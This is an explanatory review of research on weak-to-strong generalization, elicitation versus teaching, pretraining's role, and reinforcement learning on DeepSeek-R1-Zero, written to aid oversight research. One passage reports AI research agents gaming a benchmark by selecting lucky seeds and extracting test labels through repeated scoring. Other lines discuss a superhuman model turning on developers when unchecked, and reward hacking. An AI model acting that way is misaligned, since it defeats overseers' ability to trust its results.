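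In a more extreme test, every question included a sentence stating what the supervisor thought, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Any real supervisor's opinion will be harder to copy than one printed in the question. But pretraining had given the students the same knowledge with and without the added sentence, so the test shows that knowledge is not enough. Human text may therefore both help and hurt, because it teaches a model about the world and about the people who will supervise it.

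### Pretraining leakage

Their other reservation is that the pretraining text already contained examples of humans performing the tasks, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. One of their datasets, SciQ, consists of science questions, and they think it highly likely that similar questions appeared in the pretraining data in some form. A weak model supervising GPT-4 on such questions only has to bring out a kind of behaviour that GPT-4 learned from text by many people, including some who were good at the task.

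Nobody can write down examples of a superhuman judgment about whether a huge program is safe, so a superhuman model could not learn to make such judgments by observing people. If it has this ability, it may have acquired it by predicting other data or through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues suspect that such abilities are harder to elicit, which would make their results too optimistic. They expect the problem to be worse for prompting than for fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it calls for something the model has often seen.

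The chess task reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The pretraining data contained games by players rated at least 1800, so the models had seen fairly strong players' moves, which are not always the best ones. The results were worse than on language tasks, as we would expect if the concern is right, but chess differs from those tasks in too many ways for this to be good evidence.

Later work has mostly kept to tasks that people perform and write about. Wen and colleagues' task of guessing a blogger's gender is only a partial exception.

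### A test without class labels

Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment with images instead of text to avoid pretraining leakage. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The strong models had learned through DINO, a method that trains on images without category labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The researchers trained linear probes on the strong models' activations to predict AlexNet's labels, then tested the probes on another 10,000 pictures.

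| Strong model | AlexNet | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students did better than AlexNet, although neither strong model had seen class labels in pretraining. These models do not take text prompts, so prompting could not have produced the answers either. The researchers left the strong models' weights unchanged, so AlexNet's labels could not add new visual features and could only determine how the probe combined existing ones. This makes the experiment a cleaner case of elicitation than the language model experiments, where fine-tuning can change the whole network.

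The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can acquire a usable concept without ever observing people apply it. It is less clear how far this extends to the concepts that matter for oversight. Two photographs of the same breed of dog look alike, so a model that learns to represent images well will tend to place them close together, but two programs with security holes may have almost nothing in common on the surface. People can also recognise and name the image categories, so the experiment involves no superhuman knowledge.

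The stronger of the two models gained more accuracy from AlexNet's labels, but it remained 10.7 points below its ceiling, compared with 3.0 points for the other model. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but a shortfall that increases with model strength would be worrying if the gap between supervisor and model keeps growing.

The experiment also removed only the labels from pretraining, and did not include a student that started from random weights. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical reasons to think that the starting point pretraining provides is decisive.

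### When labels elicit and when they teach

A developer may be able to afford a few accurate labels as well as weak ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how to spend a fixed budget when an accurate label costs $1 and a weak label $0.10. These prices are arbitrary, and real expert labels may cost far more. With $256, the developer can buy 256 accurate labels, 2,560 weak ones or a mixture. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the weak labels and then on the accurate ones.

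Averaged over five language tasks, buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of up to $64, a mixture worked best with $256 or $512, and buying only accurate labels worked best from $1,024. The first weak labels moved the model in the right direction, but after enough of them, more brought little improvement and accurate labels became the better purchase. Llama 3 70B, the bigger model, needed fewer labels. On MMLU exam questions, 256 to 1,024 accurate labels brought out most of its knowledge, but did not do so reliably for the 8B model.

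Mallen and Belrose argue that these labels mostly elicit knowledge the model already has. After training on a few dozen or a few hundred questions, the models answered new questions on unrelated subjects more accurately than chance. A label on a question about volcanoes can't teach a model about digestion. They think the best explanation is that the models had already learned an approximate mapping from questions to correct answers in pretraining, and fine-tuning caused them to use it in their output. They also found that putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt improved fine-tuning by up to 5 percentage points for the same budget. The accuracy of the labels in the prompt hardly mattered, which suggests that the examples helped by identifying the task.

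This argument is weaker for large sets of labels, and it fails for facts that have no connection to one another. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model to match medical terms with their identifiers in a standard catalogue, where knowing one identifier is of little help in guessing another. The model reached 100% accuracy on the terms for which it had some latent knowledge and did worse on the rest. If pretraining did not supply an identifier, the model has to learn it from the labels, so it learns the wrong identifier when the supervisor's label is wrong.

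*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that post-training elicits a capability, rather than creates it, if it only makes behaviour that was already within the model's reach more reliable. Whether developers used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning does not determine which of the two happened.

Even in weak-to-strong training, some of the gain may come from what the supervisor knows. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared the student with a copy of the strong model trained on true labels. On questions the copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time, which must be due to elicitation. On questions the copy got wrong and the supervisor got right, the student was still right 42.2% of the time, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on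 by the supervisor. Some of this may be chance, since two training runs of one model rarely make exactly the same mistakes. However, students also gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors at the start (a correlation of −0.85), which fits the idea that a supervisor helps partly by knowing different things.

If so, the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit, and the supervisor does more than point to what the student already knows. The mixture of existing and newly taught knowledge may also vary from question to question. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore proposes that developers check whether the strong model already knows an answer before they rely on a weak label for it.

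### Combining the approach with other oversight

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike suggests several ways to combine the two methods. For example, people could judge a set of debates, and developers could train a strong model to extend those judgments to new debates. Developers could also break a large task into pieces small enough for people to judge, then use weak-to-strong training to build a reward model for the pieces. Or they could use a model trained this way only to check another model's behaviour, not to train that model.

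Leike likes this last use because weak-to-strong generalization has a weakness that the other approaches are meant to avoid. Developers have to take a "leap of faith on generalization" when nobody can evaluate the task. Success on other tasks is some evidence, but a superhuman model may recognise when nobody can check its answers, and Leike thinks that would be a natural time for it to turn against its developers. EleutherAI similarly concludes that good generalization has to be verified with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

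He hopes that many different checks will make lying difficult. An answer should agree with the model's own critiques of it, the model's answers to rephrased questions, the laws of logic and what researchers find in the model's activations. A model that passed every check would have to be either truthful or an extremely consistent liar. But the checks are not independent if they all rely on the same pretrained concepts. A model that had learned to report what a well-informed person would say could pass most of them and still omit what only the model knows. Burns and colleagues remark that different-looking alignment plans often rest on closely related assumptions. One of their own assumptions is that a concept such as honesty will come naturally enough to future models for developers to elicit it.

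### AI agents that search for better methods

Burns and colleagues wanted to use their approach to align a model that could then do alignment research. By April 2026, AI agents were already researching the approach. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve the PGR. The supervisor was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a base model with 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which chat reply people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

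The 0.97 figure needs some caution because the agents were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. They had no access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They also cheated in ways Wen and colleagues had not anticipated. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, and some worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction and watching the score. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which required neither the supervisor nor the student's knowledge.

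Several of the better methods depended heavily on the base model's existing knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.93, drew much of its signal from the student itself. It started with contrast-consistent search and used a majority vote of the weak labels to determine which of the two resulting groups was right. The agents then gave more weight to examples on which the probe and the supervisor agreed, and adjusted the student so that its preference stayed confident and consistent when the two replies were swapped.

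Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on two new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. The second-best method reached 0.75 for mathematics but made results worse for code. Wen and colleagues explain that this second method relied on the student's answers before fine-tuning, which were much poorer for code.

They also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data. It combined the supervisor's labels with the base model's own preferences, giving more weight to the base model where the supervisor seemed unreliable. The improvement was half a point, within noise, because the base model's preferences on this data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, because they only asked the model to choose between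 "A" and "B" without any reasoning, but their results can't rule out that the base model had little to elicit. The researchers had made sure that the student could not solve their test tasks by recalling memorised pretraining data. This does not remove pretraining leakage, since the student had still read a lot of human writing about what makes an answer good.

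## Weak supervision tested across pretraining checkpoints

Burns and colleagues tested only students that had finished pretraining, so their results cannot show how much pretraining a student needs. Yao and colleagues investigated this by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, as students. They trained each checkpoint separately on labels from the same weak supervisor.

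### The checkpoint study

The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models with about seven billion parameters each. The supervisors were smaller models from the same families, Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The task was to predict which of two replies was more helpful in one dataset and more harmless in the other. From each dataset, the researchers took 4,000 examples with true labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. Each student made one training pass through the supervisor's labels, and the results are averages over five runs.

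Both models showed the same pattern on both datasets. At the earliest checkpoints (about the first 15 for Pythia), the student did worse than its supervisor. Its accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and levelled off, with some fluctuations.

All the Pythia students had the same number of parameters, so something the later ones learned from text must have enabled them to beat their supervisor. The study can't show what that was, because models gain facts, concepts and skills together during pretraining.

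The early failures are not very surprising, because a large model pretrained on very little text is not really stronger than a trained small model and might lose to it even if given true labels. Yao and colleagues did train ceiling models on true labels, but their curves compare the students only with the supervisor, so they don't show whether later students recovered a larger share of the gap (the PGR) or the same share of a growing gap.

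Yao and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors in the weak labels. But linear probes they trained on true labels also stopped improving after an initial rise. The plateau may mean that pretraining had stopped adding features that helped with this task.

### What the linear probes add

The probes read the activations in each checkpoint's last layer. Yao and colleagues compared the probes' accuracy with the weakly supervised students' accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. They also checked how closely the students' accuracy followed the checkpoints' evaluation loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

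| Student and data | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Any two quantities that rise early in training will correlate, so the first column means little by itself. The comparison with loss is more informative. In three of the four cases, how clearly a checkpoint represented the relevant concept was a better predictor than its overall loss on text. For OLMo on helpfulness, the two were equally good predictors.

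The correlation has a simpler explanation, however. According to the paper's main text, the student was a linear head on a frozen network, which makes it a linear probe trained on weak labels. Its accuracy should therefore follow that of a probe trained on true labels.

Freezing the network also makes pretraining necessary by design, because training on weak labels can then only combine features the network already has, as in the AlexNet experiment. A student that could change all its weights might make up for weaker pretraining. The paper's appendix describes the models as fine-tuned, so it is unclear how strictly the weights were frozen.

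### A theory of the starting point

Yao and colleagues also offer a theory of why pretraining matters. They represent each input as a list x of d numbers and assume that the true answer depends only on how far x extends along one direction, v*. The student is represented by another direction, w, and learning means turning w towards v*. The overlap between w and v* is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

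A random start has almost no overlap with v*. In d dimensions, the overlap is typically about 1/√d. For d = 10,000, that is 0.01, or an angle of 89.4°. The researchers adapt a 2025 result by Jones-McCormick and colleagues to show that a student with a random start learns essentially nothing, even from true labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to d.

In the theory, pretraining gives the student a better starting point. The inputs vary more along one direction, v, than along any other, and principal component analysis can find v without labels. If v is close to v*, the student starts close to the truth. The method can't distinguish v from −v, so the weak labels are used to choose between them.

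Once the student is close enough, its training pulls it towards v* with a strength of at least

μD² − φD

where D is the distance between w and v*, μ measures how strongly true labels would pull, and φ limits how far the supervisor's systematic errors can distort this pull. The expression is positive only while D is greater than φ/μ. If φ/μ is 0.3, the guaranteed pull ends about 17° from the truth. Collecting more labels doesn't change this limit, because the supervisor keeps making the same kind of mistake.

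The proof guarantees only that directions within a small angle of v* are close enough, from 0.6° to 6.1° depending on the target function. In simulations, directions up to about 50° away were close enough.

The theorem guarantees only that the student stays inside the region, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that pretraining lets a student surpass its supervisor. A student inside the region is closer to the truth than any supervisor outside it, but the student started inside, so it already had this advantage once the labels had settled the choice between v and −v. The theorem shows no gain over a supervisor inside the region. The weak labels exert no pull at the supervisor's own direction, so φ must be at least μ times the supervisor's distance from v*, and the bound on the student's error is therefore no lower than the supervisor's own error.

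### How weak labels can improve a student

A simple piece of geometry suggests what the labels can add beyond one choice of sign. The direction that fits the weak labels best is the supervisor's own. Suppose the student turns steadily from its starting direction towards the supervisor's, and that the two have unrelated errors, in the sense that they deviate from v* at right angles to each other. If the student starts with overlap a and the supervisor has overlap g, the best overlap the student reaches on the way is

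√((a² + g² − 2a²g²) / (1 − a²g²))

For a supervisor with an overlap of 0.5, this gives:

| Student's overlap at the start | Best overlap on the way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

A student with no initial overlap can only become as good as its supervisor. A student that starts at 0.4, slightly worse than the supervisor, can overtake it because their different errors partly cancel. If training continues, the student learns the supervisor's errors and its overlap falls back to the supervisor's 0.5. Real training doesn't follow such a direct path, but the calculation explains why a good start and early stopping can matter.

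Yao and colleagues ran simulations with a supervisor at 0.5 and students starting at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The student that started at 0.1 never caught up. Those that started at 0.7 or higher moved closer to the truth, then slowly slipped back towards the supervisor's level. These students started ahead of the supervisor, so their success is little evidence that weak labels can help a student overtake it. A separate simulation provides better evidence, because a student with a larger initial error than the supervisor's still overtook it at a suitable learning rate.

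The result about random starts is also limited to target functions with no overall linear or quadratic trend, such as z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along v*. A randomly initialised student could follow such a trend. The student fails even with true labels, so the result concerns hard targets in general and is not specific to weak supervision.

The limit on the number of examples also matters. Awano and Suzuki, in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, cite earlier work in which ordinary step-by-step training does find such a direction, but needs on the order of d² examples for a target like z³ − 3z, or about 100 million when d = 10,000. They also cite a method that transforms the labels first and needs only about d examples when the target is a polynomial. A random start can therefore work in principle, but it severely handicaps the usual training procedure.

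### Gains without pretraining

A student can also outperform its supervisor without any pretraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Training adjusts only the second layer, which combines the random features. The supervisor has few features and learns from true labels. The student has many more features and learns only from the supervisor.

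The proof requires the student to be much larger than the supervisor and to stop training early. The target must also lie mainly in the directions that the student's network learns fastest. As a special case, suppose the target lies entirely in one such direction, is scaled so that always answering zero gives a squared error of 1, and the supervisor's error is 0.2. Because the supervisor is the best fit that its few features allow, it reproduces the target at 80% of its true size and adds errors in unrelated directions. The shortfall in size accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of the error, and the unrelated errors for the other 0.16.

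A student that learns the target's direction and stops before learning the other directions has an error of 0.04. If it trains for too long, it also learns the supervisor's other errors, and its error returns to 0.2.

In this example the student's error is the square of the supervisor's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that this kind of improvement can occur more generally in random feature networks, and that it is the largest improvement allowed by a bound from Medvedev and colleagues. It also identifies conditions under which the student gains nothing. According to *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression*, the gain can be large enough to change the scaling law that describes how the student's error falls as resources grow.

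The effect also does not depend on fixed random features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves a gain when a linear image network supervises a nonlinear one that learns its own features. Awano and Suzuki point out that the student in that proof has no knowledge from pretraining.

Yao and colleagues call pretraining "fundamentally necessary" in their conclusion, but in an appendix they accept these counterexamples and limit the claim to language models. The narrower claim is easier to defend. In the counterexamples, the student still needs a tendency to learn the right pattern before it learns the supervisor's mistakes, and that tendency comes from the design of its network. A network can plausibly favour smooth or simple functions from the start, but there is no similar reason to expect a randomly initialised network to favour the concepts "harmful" or "true" over "what a reviewer would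 say".

### Labels that are barely better than chance

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that a supervisor close to chance cannot produce a student with a small squared error. In the example above, a supervisor with an error of 0.99 reproduces the target at only 1% of its size. A student that filters out every unrelated error still has an error of 0.99², or about 0.98.

But that student's output always has the right sign, so if the task is to answer yes or no and the sign is the answer, the student answers every question correctly. The student's success therefore depends heavily on whether the task is to estimate a quantity or to classify.

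Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove a result of this kind for classification. The supervisor's labels can be almost indistinguishable from random guesses, and the student can be fully capable of copying them, yet the student's accuracy still approaches 100% if it receives enough of them. Its accuracy is

½ + (1/π) · arctan(λ)

where λ is the ratio of the true signal that survives training to everything else the student has picked up. An accuracy of 53% corresponds to λ = 0.1, and 97% to λ = 10. Under the right conditions, additional weak labels increase λ because the true signal accumulates faster than the errors.

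Weak labels may still be a poor substitute for true ones. For one choice of parameters, a supervisor trained on 1,000 true labels would have to provide about 4,000 weak labels to train the student, but about 60 true labels would be enough to train it directly. These figures are only illustrative, because the theorem describes what happens as the numbers grow without limit.

Yao and colleagues' theory and this result both give pretraining a role, but they differ in how much they require of it. Wu and Sahai describe the inputs to their models as idealised pretrained features. The student's features give more weight to the true direction than the supervisor's do. Without this advantage there is no gain, so a model can't improve by labelling data for itself. But the advantage can be too faint for principal component analysis to detect in the unlabelled data. In Yao and colleagues' theory, pretraining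 has to place the student near the answer. Here it only has to make the true direction stand out slightly, and the weak labels provide the remaining information the student needs.

This is easier with a linear classifier because it has no region where training stalls, so a poor start is not the obstacle it is in Yao and colleagues' model. Which theory better describes a language model probably depends on how much the model's features change during fine-tuning.

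### Pretrained features and latent concepts

Awano and Suzuki give pretraining a role between these two. They assume that pretraining has already narrowed the strong model's options to a small family of directions that contains the right one. The weak labels then supply the information needed to pick out that direction.

Suppose inputs have 10,000 dimensions and pretraining has narrowed the search to a 100-dimensional subspace. A random start within the subspace has an overlap of about 0.1 with the true direction, ten times as much as a random start in the full space. The student then needs on the order of 100^1.5 = 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the easiest target that the theorem covers, ordinary training without the subspace would need about 10^12 examples. Much of this saving comes from transforming the labels, which could reduce the number to about 10,000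 without any pretraining. Knowing the subspace accounts for the remaining factor of ten.

This theory assumes a supervisor that is not very weak. With a subspace of 100 dimensions, the supervisor's errors must be no larger than about 0.1 on the scale the theorem uses, and the theorem never guarantees that the student's errors will be smaller than the supervisor's. It explains how a few labels can bring out a pretrained feature, but not how a student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. It does prove that the student needs fewer examples and retains its other abilities, which standard fine-tuning can damage when they rely on similar features.

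Somerstep and colleagues (2025) treat pretrained knowledge as a set of latent concepts. According to Yao and colleagues' summary of their work, the student can use weak labels as noisy evidence of the intended concept if the right answer is a mixture of concepts it already has. Otherwise, the student learns the supervisor's systematic errors. This resembles EleutherAI's Bayesian account, which has a strong prior towards the true rule. Somerstep and colleagues' account also allows for failure when the student has the right concept, since plain fine-tuning may not use the labels as evidence in this way.

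Wu and Sahai read the same work as claiming that plain fine-tuning on weak labels tends to fail, and they present their theorem as giving conditions under which it succeeds. The disagreement is partly about assumptions, because Wu and Sahai assume features that already give extra weight to the truth, so a simple fitting procedure is enough.

All these theories assume that the model has the useful knowledge, whether as a direction, a subspace or a set of concepts. They can show what would follow if pretraining supplied that knowledge, but experiments are needed to establish that a real model has it.

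### Removing knowledge from the pretraining data

Withholding some knowledge during pretraining is one way to test whether later training can make up for its absence. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about a sensitive scientific subject that people could misuse. The filtered models knew little about the subject, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

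They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about the subject. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models in which developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after ordinary pretraining.

This contrast is good evidence that eliciting knowledge differs from teaching it. Weak supervision usually uses far less data than the filtered models withstood. Each of Yao and colleagues' students saw at most about four million tokens, even counting both replies in every example, and the labels carried only a tiny part of the information in those tokens.

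The filtered models lacked facts about the subject but could still understand and apply them when they appeared in the prompt. A supervisor could therefore make up for some missing facts by giving the model documents or a search tool, as long as someone has written those facts down.

The experiment is weaker evidence about concepts such as "harmful" or "true", because O'Brien and colleagues removed one specialised subject and tried to restore it with relevant text rather than with labels from a weak supervisor. A closer test would be to filter out a general concept, such as what makes an answer misleading, and then see whether weak labels could restore it. That would be much harder, because people rely on such concepts when they write about almost anything.

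## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on a pretrained model

O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge from pretraining but allowed it to be restored in later training. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek did the opposite, keeping pretraining intact and removing most of the human guidance that usually follows it. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, using automatic checks of the model's answers instead of worked examples of reasoning or human ratings. R1-Zero therefore falls between the methods described so far and systems such as AlphaZero, which had no pretraining.

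### The reward and the training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic that a program can mark. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. No reward depends on what the reasoning contains. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and they avoided neural reward models because they had seen models learn to exploit them.

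For each question, the model writes 16 attempts. Each attempt receives an "advantage", which compares its reward rᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose four of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already gets some of the questions right some of the time.

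Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The attempts also became much longer, and the model increasingly went back over earlier steps or tried another approach, often after writing "wait".

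Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that the model developed by itself. But they also explain that the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including so much mathematics and code that the data must have included a large amount of worked reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models. According to Guo and colleagues, this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then finds and improves the good ones.

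### Pass@k and the case for sharpening

Higher accuracy could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt solves a problem with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the score on a test is the average over its problems. For example, a base model that solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. If, after training, it solves 70 of the problems 60% of the time and the other 30 never, its pass@1 rises to 42% but its pass@256 falls to 70%.

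Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and problems that include images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small k, but the base models caught up at large k and usually overtook them. The table shows how one 7-billion-parameter model changed during training on competition mathematics.

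| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model of this size solved 23 at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning brings out reasoning the base model already had and adds no new reasoning. By contrast, a distilled model, which is trained on a stronger model's solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

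The results vary more than this conclusion suggests. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three produced models with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on new problems, and all six did on an easier test. On coding tasks, the trained model solved at least one problem that its starting model had not.

A model can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, which becomes more likely with hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions to the hardest problems by hand and judged most of them sound. But one of the two solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic mistakes. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel, so the final answer is right. One example doesn't overturn the result, but it suggests that pass@k overstates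 base models' ability in mathematics. This objection is weaker for code, where it is very hard to pass all the tests by luck.

More recent small-scale evidence also favours sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The base model's pass@1 on them was already 23.5%, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain came from better formatting, although longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

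Yue and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, which is far larger and was trained for far longer than the model in the table. They leave open whether more training would let a model surpass its base model.

### Evidence that training can add skills

*ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). But with an ordinary language model, nobody knows whether the pretraining text already contained the method that appears after reinforcement learning.

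Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of symbols. Its rules turn certain strings into a single symbol, so "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a". In pretraining, the model saw only single replacements. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to a target symbol and received a reward only if the last symbol was right. Working through the harder problems one replacement at a time would have exceeded the limit of 256 tokens, so the model had to find shortcuts to solve them.

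On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". These combined steps became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single replacements at around 12,500, which suggests that short experiments can miss such gains. In a second experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

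Imitating successful attempts did not work as well. Suppose four of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in two of the four successes and nine of the 12 failures. Imitation trains the model to repeat the step because two of the successes contain it. The group comparison used for R1-Zero discourages the step, in proportion to the difference between its rates in successes and failures, 2/4 − 9/12 = −0.25. The same method would reinforce an invalid step that appeared at a higher rate in successes than in failures.

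The model learned a shorter way to solve the problems. The symbols and rules were the same at every level, and with a higher token limit, the pretrained model might have solved more of the hard problems one replacement at a time. Still, the combined steps were new and the model could reuse them, so "sharpening" describes the change poorly.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on artificial word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems in this range. It raised pass@128 on longer problems, provided the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only sometimes. Yue and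 colleagues mostly used kinds of mathematics and code that pretraining covers well, so Zhang and colleagues would expect no gain at large k.

The second experiment by Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data put the same arithmetic in a second setting, such as teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. When pretraining contained none of the second setting, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning on both settings failed to transfer the model's skill to it. With 1%, all of it very simple problems, the trained model could solve problems of up to 20 operations in that setting. In a corpus of ten billion tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens.

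The evidence from chess is more mixed. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on lists of possible continuations and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Pass@1 kept rising during reinforcement learning, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. On easy puzzles, training mainly reinforced correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never produced, but also reinforced some wrong ones. Models with more pretraining improved faster and performed better in the end.

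Part of the dispute is about words. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would produce any solution. If the base model's probability of producing a solution is one in a million, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding it in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the probability to one half, one can still call this sharpening, but for most practical purposes the model has gained an ability. As with arguments in debate, training must have built up to such a solution from parts that appeared more often.

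### Facts, concepts and skills

All these experiments mainly test skills, such as carrying out a longer calculation or choosing a move, and provide little evidence about learning facts. A reward can teach a fact if the model happens to guess it, which is easy in a multiple-choice test, and R1-Zero's training included 22,000 science questions of that kind. But the fact then comes from an answer key that people wrote. If a question has thousands of possible answers and the model has never read the right one, it will rarely get a reward to learn from.

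The experiments also don't test whether reinforcement learning can supply the concepts "correct" or "harmful". R1-Zero didn't have to judge whether its answers were correct, because a program checked them. When Guo and colleagues trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they also wanted it to be helpful and harmless, which no program could check. For helpfulness, they used a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had compared. For harmlessness, they used a second reward model trained on answers labelled safe or unsafe. They added these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training against them may lead to reward hacking. This method is close to RLAIF and depends on a pretrained judge in the same way.

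### What this means for oversight

If reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to write certain solutions that the base model could already write, the knowledge that elicitation tries to draw out is still there. Pretraining has given both models some idea of how people judge such solutions. The main complication is that training may make some correct solutions rarer, so a developer who wants to know what a model can do should sample the base model too.

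If training adds skills, the model may represent facts that no human text contained. In the artificial language, "bae" can become "a", but no step in the pretraining data showed this. The trained model applies the rule reliably, but it may not represent "this step is valid" in a form that a supervisor could elicit. Burns and colleagues suspected that such abilities are harder to elicit, but none of these experiments tested this.

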